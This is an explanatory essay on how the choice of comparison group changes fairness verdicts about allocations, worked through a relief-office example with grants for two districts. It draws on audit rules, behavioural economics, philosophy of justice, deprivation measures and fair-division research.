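# Choosing the comparison group when an AI system judges whether an allocation is fair

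## How the comparison group changes a fairness verdict

A comparison group is the set of people, past or present, whose shares are used to judge someone else's. Most fairness judgments depend on one, and two reasonable comparison groups can lead to opposite verdicts on the same allocation. A cash grant can look generous beside what the neighbours received and stingy beside what people in the next district received. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers have all studied how people and institutions choose these groups. The choice now also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems score and rank applicants for jobs and benefits, auditors check those systems for gaps between groups, and people ask language models whether a division is fair.

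### Eight households and four grants

Suppose a relief office serves two districts, Hill and Port, with four households each. Yearly incomes, in thousands, are 40, 60, 80 and 100 in Hill and 90, 110, 140 and 180 in Port. The office has four equal grants and wants its software to give them to the households with the lowest incomes, which could mean the lowest overall or the lowest in each district. If the software ranks all eight households together, the grants go to those earning 40, 60, 80 and 90. If it ranks each district separately and selects the bottom two in each, they go to those earning 40, 60, 90 and 110. The results differ only in whether the fourth grant goes to the Hill household earning 80 or the Port household earning 110.

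An auditor might begin with the impact ratio, which is one group's rate of receiving a benefit divided by the rate of the group that receives it most often. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. Under the joint ranking, Port's rate is 1/4 and Hill's is 3/4, so Port's ratio is 0.33 and the scheme looks heavily biased against Port. But Port is richer, so the auditor might instead try conditioning, which means comparing groups only among people who are alike in some respect, such as need. Under the joint ranking, every household below 100 receives the benefit, so the ratio among them is 1 and the apparent bias disappears. The district ranking reverses both results.

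| | Joint ranking | District ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Households paid | 40, 60, 80, 90 | 40, 60, 90, 110 |
| Rate among all households | Hill 3/4, Port 1/4 | Hill 2/4, Port 2/4 |
| Impact ratio | 0.33 | 1 |
| Rate among households below 100 | Hill 3/3, Port 1/1 | Hill 2/3, Port 1/1 |
| Impact ratio below 100 | 1 | 0.67 |

Conditioning does not settle the argument either, because someone has to choose the cut-off. If it moves from 100 to 120, the joint ranking pays three of four in Hill and one of two in Port (a ratio of 0.67), while the district ranking pays two of four and two of two (0.5), so now neither scheme has equal rates. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), which deals with decisions to detain defendants, formally defines conditioning as detaining an equal proportion of each racial group after controlling for a limited set of "legitimate" risk factors (the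 paper's quotation marks), such as the number of prior convictions. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) recommends a conditional measure where a confounding factor is known, because plain equality of rates ignores background differences between the groups. That advice is sound, but it assumes agreement on which differences are only background.

At the University of California, Berkeley, in the autumn of 1973, 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants were admitted, an impact ratio of about 0.8 for women. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) gives the rates for several departments, and women had the higher rate in all but two of them. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, arose because men and women applied in different proportions to departments that were easy and hard to enter. Comparing applicants within each department is the natural way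 to check an admissions committee for bias, but it hides the problem if the concern is why the university offered so few places in the subjects women chose.

*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) observes that if any group could count, however artificial, some group would always fail a parity test. The paper is about error rates in criminal trials, but the same point applies to grants. If the four households without a grant form one group and the other four form another, the grant rates are 0 and 1 under either ranking. The choice of groups therefore needs a justification that the award figures do not provide.

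In *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) propose a protocol for auditing automated decisions about people in places. Its first step is to declare who is comparable before anyone examines the outcomes. They argue that an auditor should remove the part of a recorded feature that location explains and compare people on the remainder. A crude version for Hill and Port subtracts each district's average income, 70 and 130, from its households' incomes. That leaves −30, −10, 10 and 30 in Hill, and −40, −20, 10 and 50 in Port. The households with the four lowest figures are the same four that receive grants under the district ranking. An adjustment meant to stop location from conferring an advantage has therefore moved a grant from a household with an income of 80 to one with an income of 110.

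Jafta and colleagues accept location as a factor in the price of flood insurance, because a desert and a rainy plain carry different physical risks, but reject it in a credit score that falls because the borrower lives in a poor neighbourhood. Whether location should count for a cash grant presumably depends on what the money is for. If food and rent cost twice as much in Port, there is a good case for the district ranking. If prices are the same, there seems to be little reason for the household on 80 to lose its place.

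### Last year's income and another country's poverty line

A baseline is a person's own earlier situation, used as the standard for judging the present one. The Port household on 110 had 200 last year, so it has lost 45% of its income. The Hill household on 80 had 70, so it has gained 14%. An office that exists to cushion sudden losses would give the fourth grant to the Port household, and it could defend the decision without mentioning districts.

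Baselines strongly affect people's fairness judgments. For *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler read short scenarios over the telephone to residents of Toronto and Vancouver. In one, a photocopying shop pays its only employee $9 an hour, local unemployment rises, and other small shops start to hire reliable workers at $7. In one version, the owner cuts the employee's wage to $7, which 83% of respondents called unfair. In another, the employee leaves and the owner hires a replacement at $7, which 73% found acceptable. The work and the new wage are the same in both versions, but only the original employee had been earning $9 at the shop.

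The verdict can also depend on whether the baseline is measured in money or in purchasing power. In the same surveys, 62% of respondents objected to a 7% pay cut during a recession without inflation, while 78% accepted a 5% raise with inflation at 12%, though the loss of purchasing power is about the same. An office that compares incomes with last year's must therefore decide whether to adjust for inflation.

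Finally, the office could use a poverty line of 30 from a poorer country. No household in Hill or Port falls below that line, so by that standard the office has no case for paying any grants.

A line of this kind is a noncomparative standard, which judges a person's share without looking at anyone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* gives the example of dividing a pie. John's fair slice normally depends on how many other people have a claim, but if somebody has already promised him the whole pie, facts about John are enough. The two kinds of standard can conflict. If several candidates deserve an academic honour about equally and there are too few honours for all of them, honouring only some is unfair to the rest by comparison, while honouring none gives every candidate less than they deserve. With a minimum of 100, the relief office would pay the same four households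 as under the joint ranking, but if it had only three grants, the minimum alone would not settle who goes without.

Many fixed lines are also derived from a comparison group. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) describes how the World Bank sets its international poverty line. The Bank collects national poverty lines, which range from $1.48 a day in the Democratic Republic of Congo to $43.16 in Norway after adjusting for prices, and takes the median of those from low-income countries. In June 2025 the median of 23 such lines was $3.04, so the Bank raised its line from $2.15 to $3. The estimated number of people in extreme poverty rose by 125 million, even though the new data showed somewhat higher incomes for the world's poorest than before. The line rose mostly because several low-income countries had raised their own.

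The World Bank deliberately based its $3 poverty line on the poorest countries. Its *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed* (August 2026) defends the line as a way to track those in greatest need and as a reflection of how those countries define poverty. The World Bank's *Measuring Poverty* gives two further lines, $4.20 and $8.30, which are the medians for lower-middle-income and upper-middle-income countries. About one person in ten worldwide is poor by the $3 line, and nearly half are poor by the $8.30 line. According to Our World in Data, a threshold near $30, like the United Kingdom's, would raise the share to 80%. The share can vary even more within a single country. GlobalDev, a blog on development research, puts 2.8% of Indonesians below a line of $2.15 and 97.5% below one of $21.50.

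### The kinds of comparison group

In their 2026 review, *An agenda for real-world fairness research to inform policy and organizations*, the economists Fehr and Wu use the term "reference group" for the individual or group with whom people compare their own outcomes when they judge fairness. Possible reference groups include coworkers, neighbours, people in the same occupation, past selves and the nation as a whole. Which one comes to mind depends on the setting. People think of neighbours for housing and safety, coworkers for wages and promotions, and national groups in arguments over redistribution. Even "coworkers" can mean different groups, and Fehr and Wu do not think anyone can yet predict whether workers at a firm that publishes everyone's pay will react most to gaps within their team, their occupation or the entire firm.

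The Hill and Port example already includes most of these groups. The district ranking compares neighbours, last year's income compares people with their past selves, and the line of 30 brings in another country. To add coworkers, suppose the person earning 100 in Hill and the person earning 140 in Port do the same job in the same warehouse. They may never think about the gap between their incomes as residents of two districts, but they will want it explained as coworkers.

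A reference population is a more technical kind of group, the sample whose measurements define what counts as normal in a score. The person being scored may not know anyone in the sample, and the measurements may be decades old. For the Port household on 90, the percentage of the sample that has less is 0% if the sample is Port, 37.5% if it is all eight households, and 75% if it is Hill. Software could accurately report any of these figures as the household's position.

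Every household belongs to many comparison groups and has a different figure in each. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference class problem, and formal measures of deprivation also have it. Aid programmes face it when they decide whether to rank households within a village or across a nation.

### Three questions to keep apart

Much of the confusion about comparison groups comes from mixing up three questions. The first is whom people compare themselves with, which surveys and experiments can answer. The second is whom a given system compares in practice, which anyone with access to its rules, code and data can find out. The third is whom the system should compare, and answering that requires an argument about what the benefit is for and who has a claim to it.

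Kahneman and colleagues called their approach "purely descriptive" and used "fair" as shorthand for what "a substantial majority of the population studied thinks" fair. They also gave designers of AI systems a reason for caution. In their account, an existing wage or price serves as the reference because it is normal, not because it is just, and terms that people resent at first can become the reference in time. If the relief office ran the district ranking for ten years, Hill's residents might well stop objecting. A survey would then find the scheme acceptable even though the household on 80 still had no grant.

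The answer to the first question still matters to anyone who runs a scheme because, as Fehr and Wu warn, policymakers who pick the wrong reference group risk misreading how fair people think a policy is and mispredicting how they will respond. They add that political and economic actors may deliberately shape whom people see as relevant others, so people's comparisons are partly a product of institutions. Even if everyone in Hill and Port sincerely agreed that the poorest should come first, they could still disagree over the fourth grant. Kahneman and colleagues expected the sharpest disputes where two reference points are available and lead to different assessments.

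### Where AI enters

The comparison group most often affects a fairness verdict through scores and rankings. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) applies to hiring software that produces outputs such as scores, tags, recommendations or rankings. For software that scores people, the auditor must calculate each category's "scoring rate", the share of its members who score above the median of the full sample. Because the median depends on who is in the sample, the same score can be above the median in a weak pool of applicants and below it in a strong one.

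The result of an audit can depend on how it groups applicants. *Bias Audit*, in the Rules of the City of New York, includes a worked example with 2,571 applicants of known sex and ethnicity. When applicants are split by sex, selection looks almost even, with an impact ratio of 0.979 for women. When they are split by race and ethnicity, the lowest ratio is 0.84, for Black applicants. When they are split by both, it is 0.789, for the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. An auditor may leave out any category with less than 2% of the data, which makes the lowest ratio 0.806, for Black men. The city sensibly requires all three splits, but they all compare applicants with other applicants and leave out people who never applied.

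The threshold for calling a gap unfair also depends on the population. Jafta and colleagues simulated cities in which they knew which systems were fair. A threshold taken from another population flagged up to 21.0% of the fair systems as unfair. When they calibrated each audit on the population being audited, that figure fell to between 3.4% and 6.2%, close to the intended 5%, but the detection rate also fell, from 27.4% to 22.4%. Simulations cannot show how often real audits make this error, but these establish that if a regulator sets a single threshold, audits may flag a fair system in one city and miss an unfair one in another.

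In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) cast each language model as one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure and varied both the question and the information. In one prompt, the treasure is worth $236 to the model's pirate, whose own share is worth $73, and the question is whether the share is acceptable. The share passes the test of proportionality, under which each of n people gets at least 1/n of the total value as they see it, because a quarter of $236 is $59. The pirate would still envy a shipmate who held the stone bust, the diamond and the radio, worth $101 by the same valuation, but the model can't tell whether anyone does because this prompt doesn't show how the others split the rest. In other versions, Han and colleagues showed the model every pirate's bundle and asked whether it would keep its own or swap.

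## Philosophical arguments about whose shares count

The pirates in Han and colleagues' study could check whether a share was worth a quarter of the treasure without knowing how the rest of the crew had split what was left. Philosophers disagree about how much such a check can tell us about fairness. Some think that justice, or at least a large part of it, can be judged one person at a time. Others think we can't call a share fair without knowing what other people received, and they disagree about which other people count.

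### Judging one person at a time

The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished comparative from noncomparative justice in *Noncomparative Justice* (1974). In comparative justice, as Thomas explains in *Giving Each Person Her Due* (2012), someone divides a limited benefit or burden within a class of people, and each award has to take account of what it leaves for the others. Under a noncomparative standard, other people's needs may affect what a person gets, because an office can run out of money and withhold what it owes, but in Feinberg's words, "no new data can upset our judgement about what is his due".

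Thomas mainly discusses rescues, such as a boat that can reach one person on one island or five on another. Thomas argues that each of the six is owed rescue noncomparatively, and that the five are a mere collection, since only chance put them on the same island. A welfare programme is different because it has something to divide and a class of beneficiaries definable in advance, such as the citizens of a political community. Thomas imagines a civil servant who decides every case on its own merits and bankrupts the programme after a thousand claimants, so that the next person gets nothing even though each decision might be correct taken alone.

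Thomas's requirement of an independent criterion rules out some comparison groups, such as "households that received no grant", whose membership depends on the awards. "Residents of Port" and "residents of Hill or Port" both meet the requirement, so it doesn't settle the dispute over the relief office's fourth grant.

It is also unclear how much of justice is noncomparative. Samuel Scheffler argued that desert is the wrong basis for distributing resources, because what a person deserves depends only on facts about that person, while a just share depends on facts about others. *Desert Holistic and Individualistic* (2014) replies that desert is partly comparative.

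Harry Frankfurt took the noncomparative view further in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), arguing that money matters morally only in whether each person has enough, and that if everyone did, it would not matter morally who had more. In one of his cases, ten people each need five units of some resource to live, but there are only forty units. If they divide it equally, each gets four and everyone dies, whereas giving five units each to eight people could save those eight.

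Larry Temkin's *Inequality* (2001) accepts that verdict about extreme scarcity but treats equality as one ideal among several. On this view, if the people are equally deserving, an inequality between those who live and those who die is very bad, but letting everyone die to remove it would be worse. Cases like Frankfurt's therefore show only that other values can outweigh equality, not that equality has no value. The dispute then moved to people who are all well off, a case that a relief office can probably set aside. Roger Crisp defended a sufficiency principle based on compassion for the badly off, partly with a case about Beverly Hills, and Temkin's *Egalitarianism Defended* (2003) responded.

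Scarcity below the line is a harder problem. Suppose "enough" means 100, each grant is worth 20, and the office has only two. To give as many households as possible enough, it should pay the households on 80 and 90, since a grant takes each of them to 100 or more. The households on 40 and 60 would stay below the line even with a grant, so they get nothing. Most people would want the office to give some weight to how far below the line a household is, and that means comparing the households with one another. Frankfurt's idea of enough is also hard to administer, because he meant roughly the amount a particular person could reasonably be content with, and income registers don't record that. Agencies use a common line instead, often one based on other people's living standards, as the World Bank's is.

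### A noncomparative test for algorithms

*Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions* (Telukunta and Nadendla, 2021) proposes comparing the outcome a system gives each person with the outcome an expert auditor thinks that person should receive. Most fairness measures in machine learning instead compare one person or group with another. Under the proposed measure, a system is noncomparatively fair, to within a tolerance ε, if d(g(x), f(x)) < ε for every person x, where f(x) is the auditor's outcome for x, g(x) is the system's, and d is the distance between the two. To audit college admissions this way, the auditor would read one applicant's grades, projects and internships, decide what should happen, and check that against the system's decision, without comparing the applicant with anyone else.

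Telukunta and Nadendla then prove that a system can inherit comparative fairness from its auditor. Suppose the auditor gives similar people outcomes no more than δ apart, and the system's outcome for each person is less than ε from the auditor's. Then the system's outcomes for two similar people are less than 2ε + δ apart, because the system can differ from the auditor by almost ε for each person. For example, if the auditor scores similar applicants within 1 point of each other and the system stays less than 2 points from the auditor, similar applicants end up less than 5 points apart. With an extra assumption about how smoothly selection rates change, a similar bound holds for gaps between groups.

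The bound is useless for yes-or-no decisions, because it only limits the gap between two outcomes to a value above 2, and that gap can never exceed 1. For this part of their tests, Telukunta and Nadendla therefore used the ten-point risk score from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. Their "auditor" was a rule they wrote themselves, based on prior offences, the charge and age, and it did not treat similar people similarly.

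The larger difficulty is finding a fair auditor. In their tests of yes-or-no decisions, Telukunta and Nadendla checked their auditor rules by comparing groups. On the COMPAS data, for instance, the rates of favourable outcomes differed by 0.05 between the sexes and 0.02 between races, which they accepted as close to equal. One lending auditor in their examples looks at applicants one at a time but requires a credit score of 550 from one income group and 700 from another, so somebody has already decided that the two groups should face different standards.

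Comparisons also help people notice that something has gone wrong. *On the Identification of Fair Auditors to Evaluate Recommender Systems* (Telukunta and Nadendla, 2020) discusses a customer who accused Apple of gender bias after receiving a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although their profiles were similar. An auditor with a fixed rule could work out what limit each of them should have had, but the customer had no such rule and noticed the problem by comparing the two limits. The noncomparative test therefore seems best suited to an agency that already has an entitlement rule it trusts and wants to find cases where its software departs from that rule.

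### Who has a claim

John Broome holds that fairness is entirely comparative. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* sets out the theory and defends it against critics. Broome uses "claim" to mean a duty owed to a person that is a reason to give that person a good. Parents, for example, owe their children attention. On Broome's theory, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If an office owes one household 20 and another 60 but has only 40 left, it should pay them 10 and 30.

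This principle doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum share. An office that gives nothing to anybody has treated equal claims equally. Broome therefore adds a separate duty to satisfy claims, which lies outside fairness and can outweigh it. A doctor who can treat either one patient or two others should treat somebody, even though treating anyone leaves equal claims unequally satisfied. For the same reason, Broome recommends lotteries when people have equal claims to an indivisible good. An equal chance partly satisfies the principle, so a lottery is less fair than withholding the good but fairer than simply giving it to one claimant. According to *To be fair claims have amounts and strengths*, Hooker, Saunders and other later writers also want to take noncomparative fairness into account. Someone could then presumably complain of unfairness even when everyone else has been neglected equally.

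Broome's principle makes the claimants the comparison group, so a benefits agency has to identify them. Needing something does not by itself give a person a claim. In Piller's example, a cook who needs an onion may have a claim on a neighbour whom the cook has helped before, but hardly anyone else owes the cook an onion. Because a claim is against someone in particular, the agency has to ask whom it owes, not whom a charity or another authority owes. Those people may not match its list of applicants. If the agency owes help to everyone below some income, a household that has never heard of the scheme has the same claim as an equally poor household that applied.

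The choice of comparison group can change which of two households receives more. Suppose a household's claim is proportional to its shortfall below 120, and the office has 60 to divide in any amounts. Six households fall short by a total of 240, so a single fund covers a quarter of each shortfall. The Hill household with 80 receives 10, and the Port household with 110 receives 2.5. If the office instead gives each district its own fund of 30, Hill's fund covers 15% of each shortfall and Port's fund covers 75%, so the same two households receive 6 and 7.5. Under both schemes, payments are exactly proportional to claims among households that share a fund.

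Broome also leaves open what people have claims to. Piller's example is a scarce life-saving treatment. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young have a stronger claim than the old, but if they have a claim to medical treatment when ill, age makes no difference. The relief office faces a similar choice between a claim to a decent income, which favours the household on 80, and a claim to protection against sudden losses, which favours the one whose income fell from 200 to 110.

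### Measuring a complaint

Temkin starts from the premise that it is bad for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. Anyone in that position has a complaint, whether or not they feel it. Cowell (2006), in *Gini, Deprivation and Complaints*, distinguishes this complaint from the distress of being deprived. According to the economists Cowell and Ebert, Temkin considers three reference points for a complaint: average income, the best-off person, and everyone who is better off.

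Within Port, the household on 110 is 20 below the average of 130. It is 70 below the best-off household and 30 below the only other better-off one, so its complaint against everyone better off is 100. When the office considers both districts together, the average falls to 100 and the complaint against the average disappears. The complaints against the best-off household and against everyone better off stay the same, because nobody in Hill earns more than 110. The result is quite different for the household on 80, its rival for the fourth grant.

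| Complaint against | Household on 110 (Port) | Household on 80 (Hill) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of own district | 20 | 0 |
| Best-off in own district | 70 | 20 |
| Everyone better off in own district | 100 | 20 |
| Average of both districts | 0 | 20 |
| Best-off in both districts | 70 | 100 |
| Everyone better off in both districts | 100 | 220 |

On all three measures, the Port household has the larger complaint if we compare each household only with others in its own district, and the Hill household has the larger complaint if we compare each with households in both districts. The choice of comparison group therefore matters more here than the choice of formula.

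Temkin's view that individuals, not groups, are the proper objects of moral concern gives a reason to prefer the wider group. Temkin argues that even if white people are on average better off than black people, an egalitarian should oppose transfers from worse-off white people to better-off black people, except perhaps for indirect, long-term reasons. By the same reasoning, evening out the grant rates of Hill and Port is a poor reason to move a grant from a household on 80 to one on 110. But the argument does not establish where to draw the outer boundary, because Temkin compares people with every other member of their "situation" and leaves readers to decide how large a situation is.

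The figures in the table also measure only the size of each gap. Temkin thinks that a gap of a given size is worse for people who have less. Someone with 1,000 is half as well off as someone with 2,000, while someone with 1,000,000 is 99.9% as well off as someone with 1,001,000, though both gaps are 1,000. *The size of inequality and its badness* also distinguishes the size of an inequality from how bad it is, and says that a measure of badness might give extra weight to large gaps.

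The choice of formula matters more when the number of poor people changes. Suppose 100 people each have an income of 10 or 0. If one person has 0, that person's complaint is 9.9 against the average and 990 against everyone better off. If 99 people have 0, each has a complaint of 0.1 against the average and 10 against everyone better off. The inequality therefore becomes less bad as poverty spreads if it is judged by the largest complaint on either measure. Total complaints against the average instead rise from 9.9 when one person is poor to 250 when half are, then fall back to 9.9 when 99 are. Total complaints against the best-off person keep rising, from 10 to 500 to 990. Temkin describes reasons for all three orderings and counts at least twelve aspects of inequality that can influence such judgments.

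A programme that raises half of a poor population to the level of a small elite and leaves the other half behind may well make inequality worse, a consequence Temkin finds dismaying. He would not oppose such a programme but thinks its supporters may need to defend it on grounds other than equality.

### Whole lives or parts of lives

Each of these comparisons uses incomes from a single year. Dennis McKerlie, in *Equality and Time*, asked whether egalitarians should care about whole lives or about periods within them. The usual view had been that only whole lives count. Galanis and Veneziani (2017), in *Equality of when?*, illustrate the problem with lives divided into four stages. Half the population has 10, 10, 0 and 0 in successive stages, and the other half has 0, 0, 10 and 10. Everyone's total is 20, so whole lives are equal, but at every stage half the people have nothing.

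Temkin's version is a caste system in which everyone takes a turn in every caste. Temkin thinks this system would still be objectionable even if everyone's totals were equal, and most readers will probably agree. McKerlie's "simultaneous segments" view handles the case by adding up the inequality at each time. But Galanis and Veneziani point out that under the usual ways of adding up, this view also has an odd result, because it ranks the population that swaps places as no better than one in which half the people have 10 at every stage and the other half always have 0.

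Another view compares the same stage of different lives, such as one person's old age with another's. Suppose everyone has 10 when young and 4 when old. At any time the young have more than the old, which is objectionable on the simultaneous view but not on the other two. Galanis and Veneziani favour comparing corresponding stages when defining the ideal distribution, but accept that no single view captures every intuition about existing inequalities. Temkin thinks each view is plausible in some cases and implausible in others.

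Comparing whole lives rather than only the present could change who gets the fourth grant. Suppose the Hill household now on 80 had 200 last year, and the Port household now on 110 had 70. If two years stand in for a lifetime, their totals are 280 and 180, so the Port household has the stronger claim over a whole life, although the Hill household has the stronger claim at present.

In the original example, the Port household had an income of 200 last year and the Hill household had 70. Their totals are 310 and 150, and the Hill household is poorer on either view. The Port household's high income last year weakens its case when the office looks at totals. Neither view supports using a person's own past as a baseline, because both compare people with one another and a loss is not a claim in itself under either. An office that wants to cushion losses needs a different argument, such as that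 households paid into an insurance scheme, or that a family with a long lease cannot cut its rent as quickly as its income can fall.

### People in other countries

In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), Thomas Nagel argued that people owe equality only to those who live with them under a common state. A state forces its laws on its members and claims to do so in their name, so they are both subject to the rules and supposedly responsible for making them. This entitles them to ask why the rules leave some people with less than others for arbitrary reasons. People in different countries do not share that relation, but they still owe one another respect for basic rights and help in severe need. Those duties depend on how badly off someone is in absolute terms. In Feinberg's vocabulary, they are noncomparative, and comparative duties apply only among members of the same state.

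If Hill and Port belong to the same state, Hill's office has no reason under Nagel's argument to stop comparing at the district boundary. If Port is in another country, its households are not part of the comparison, and the office owes them nothing unless they are in severe need.

Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel replied to Nagel in *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* (2006; "No Justice Outside the State?"). They objected that he recognises too few obligations between full equality and humanitarian aid. The World Trade Organization, for example, makes rules that a country cannot realistically refuse. Cohen and Sabel argued that such bodies owe the people they affect more than emergency relief, including reasons for their decisions, some form of accountability and some weight for their interests, even if they do not owe them equal shares. On this view, people abroad could be entitled to have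 an agency consider their interests without being entitled to the same benefit as people at home.

A. J. Julius raised a different problem in *Nagel's Atlas* (2006). If equality is owed only to people in whose name a state acts, a tyrant who coerces people without claiming to act for them seems to owe them less than an ordinary government would. The same problem arises with benefits for migrant workers, who pay taxes and obey laws that a government may say it makes only for citizens. It would be strange if the government could remove them from the comparison group just by saying so. A defender of Nagel could interpret "in their name" broadly enough to include them, but then the argument depends mostly on who is subject to the laws and much less on who is a member.

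Cosmopolitans such as Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge object more directly to stopping the comparison at the border. People don't choose their country of birth any more than their family, so if it is unfair for family background to determine a person's prospects, it is hard to see why nationality should. Temkin's principle also makes no mention of states, and he applies it to clan leaders and their followers in societies long gone. An opposing view is that countries make their own decisions and bear responsibility for them. According to a chapter summary on the philosophy index PhilArchive, David Miller's *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007) begins from a conflict between two common intuitions: that global inequalities on the present scale are radically unjust, and that inequalities are fair once national responsibility is taken into account.

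For an office spending a national budget, this dispute mostly concerns other people's decisions, such as how much its government gives in foreign aid. An agency that works in several countries cannot avoid it. If it ranks all households together, nearly everything may go to the poorest country. If it ranks them within each country, it will sometimes pay a household in one country while refusing a worse-off household in another.

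### What a benefits agency can settle by argument

For the fourth grant, the arguments mostly favour the household on 80. Both households live under the same state, so both can demand a justification from the same office. Temkin's reasoning counts against favouring a better-off household for the sake of its district, and if the claim is to a decent income, the poorer household's claim is stronger. An office that prefers the district ranking therefore needs to justify it. It could do so by checking whether prices in Port are high enough, or whether each district raised its own half of the money and owes it to its own residents.

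The office still has to decide where to put the minimum, how quickly a claim should grow as income falls below it, and how many years of income to count. The philosophers give reasons for preferring some answers but don't supply figures. They also disagree about whether people across a border should count, so an agency that works in several countries has to take a position that many reasonable people will reject, and more income data would not settle this question or the others.

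## Comparison groups inside formal models and algorithm audits

Economists and computer scientists use formulas to turn incomes and grant rates into exact scores, but almost all of these formulas need a comparison group as an input. As with Temkin's measures of complaint, changing the group can reverse which of two households a formula ranks as worse off.

### Dislike of inequality and relative deprivation

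In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People often turn down low offers, although a purely selfish player would take anything above zero. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, explained this by assuming that some people dislike inequality, especially when they have the smaller share. In their model, the utility of player i is

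U_i = x_i − [α_i / (n − 1)] × Σ max(x_j − x_i, 0) − [β_i / (n − 1)] × Σ max(x_i − x_j, 0)

Here x_i is the player's own payoff, n is the number of players, and both sums run over every other player j. The sum after α_i adds up how far the player is behind each person who has more, and the sum after β_i adds up how far the player is ahead of each person who has less. The weights α_i and β_i measure how much the player minds being behind and being ahead.

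Fehr and Schmidt assume that β_i is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than α_i. In a game with two players, someone who is ahead and has a β of 0.5 doesn't care whether they keep a dollar or give it to the other player. α has no upper limit. Someone who is behind and has an α of 4 is willing to give up a dollar to cost the other player $1.25.

The comparison group determines n and which people the sums include. Fehr and Schmidt call the choice of reference group "ultimately an empirical question" and assume that it consists of the people playing the game. This assumption is reasonable in a laboratory, where subjects arrive as equals, know nothing about one another and get their roles at random, but none of those conditions holds in Hill and Port.

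Suppose every household there has an α of 2 and a β of 0.5. Within Port, the household on 110 is behind two others by a total of 100 and ahead of one by 20, so its utility is 110 − 2 × 100/3 − 0.5 × 20/3 = 40. The household on 80, comparing itself only with Hill, has a utility of 56.7. If each compares itself with all seven other households, the Port household's utility is 68.6 and the Hill household's is 12.9. The formula describes how much people mind a gap, so an office that knew everyone's α and β still could not use it to tell who had the better claim to a grant.

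Yitzhaki (1979), in *Relative Deprivation and the Gini Coefficient*, measured only the shortfall. The measure builds on W. G. Runciman's view that going without something is a greater deprivation when more people in the reference group have it. It counts every unit of income above a person's own, weighted by the share of the group that has that unit. In Port, two of the four households have the 30 units between 110 and 140, which adds 30 × 2/4 = 15 to the deprivation of the household on 110. One household has the next 40 units, which adds 40 × 1/4 = 10, for a total of 25. Adding up how far each better-off household is above the household's income and dividing by the size of the group gives the same answer more quickly: (30 + 70)/4 = 25.

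| | Household on 80 (Hill) | Household on 110 (Port) |
|---|---|---|
| Relative deprivation within own district | 5 | 25 |
| Relative deprivation across both districts | 27.5 | 12.5 |
| Fehr–Schmidt utility within own district | 56.7 | 40.0 |
| Fehr–Schmidt utility across both districts | 12.9 | 68.6 |

The Port household's deprivation halves in the wider group, even though its total gap to richer households is still 100, because the group has doubled in size and all the new members are poorer. Dividing by group size therefore counts a household in Port as less deprived because there are poor people in Hill, which is debatable.

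Yitzhaki also proved that average deprivation in a group equals the group's average income multiplied by its Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. Average deprivation is 12.5 in Hill and 18.75 in Port, so it is about 15.6 overall when households are compared only within their own district. It is 23.1 when all eight households are compared with each other. Treating Hill and Port as one society therefore raises measured deprivation by nearly half without changing anybody's income.

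Yitzhaki agreed with Runciman that people compare themselves with a group inside society rather than all of society, but used a single group to keep the model simple. The formula also leaves out other parts of Runciman's definition. For Runciman, people could be deprived relative to their own past, and to be deprived of something, they had to want it and think it feasible to have it. A Port household that had 200 last year might well feel deprived on 110, but the formula doesn't include last year's income. Researchers who apply the measure have to settle these questions themselves. *Use of the Yitzhaki Index As a Test of Relative Deprivation*, a review centred on 14 studies of income and health, lists finding the appropriate reference group among the major difficulties.

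### People who see only their neighbours

Fair division is the study of how to share goods among people who value them differently. In an envy-free allocation, nobody prefers another person's share to their own. In a proportional allocation, everyone gets at least the 1/n share described in the pirate example. Both definitions normally involve everybody, but in *Fair Division via Social Comparison*, Abebe, Kleinberg and Parkes (2016) studied what happens when people see only their neighbours in a network. An allocation is locally envy-free if nobody envies a neighbour. It is locally proportional if everybody values their own share at least as highly as the average of their neighbours' shares.

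One of their examples can be shown with a cake in eight slices. Ana, Ben, Cal and Dee sit in that order around a table, and each sees only the two people next to them. Ana values only slices 1, 2, 7 and 8, each at 1/4 of the cake. The others value all eight slices equally. Ana gets slice 1, Ben gets 2 and 3, Cal gets 4 and 5, and Dee gets 6, 7 and 8. Everyone has at least 1/4 of the cake by their own valuation, so the allocation is proportional. But it is not locally proportional, because Ana values Ben's share at 1/4 and Dee's at 1/2, and their average of 3/8 is more than the 1/4 she has.

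The opposite can also happen. Suppose everyone gets two slices, and Ana now values Cal's pair at 2/5 of the cake and each of the other pairs, including her own, at 1/5. By her valuation, she has as much as each of her neighbours, so the allocation is locally proportional, but she has less than 1/4 of the cake. More generally, Abebe and colleagues proved that for any two different connected networks of the same people, there are tastes for which some allocation is locally proportional in one network and not in the other.

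Envy-freeness is simpler, because removing a link can only remove a possible complaint. An allocation that is envy-free among everybody is therefore locally envy-free in any network, but the reverse does not hold. If nobody in Port can see what anybody in Hill receives, the office could give Port nothing, divide everything among Hill's households without envy among them, and still have a locally envy-free allocation. Local envy-freeness helps predict complaints, but it is a poor test of whether an agency has treated people fairly.

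Bredereck, Kaczmarczyk and Niedermeier (2020) give a workplace example in *Envy-Free Allocations Respecting Social Networks*. A company must hand out four non-financial rewards, such as a language course and a better office, to a team made up of a chief and two sales managers. If everyone compares themselves with everyone else, no allocation is envy-free. But the company believes the chief deserves more, and if the managers don't compare themselves with the chief, it can give the chief two rewards and each manager one. This solution is justified only if the chief does deserve more.

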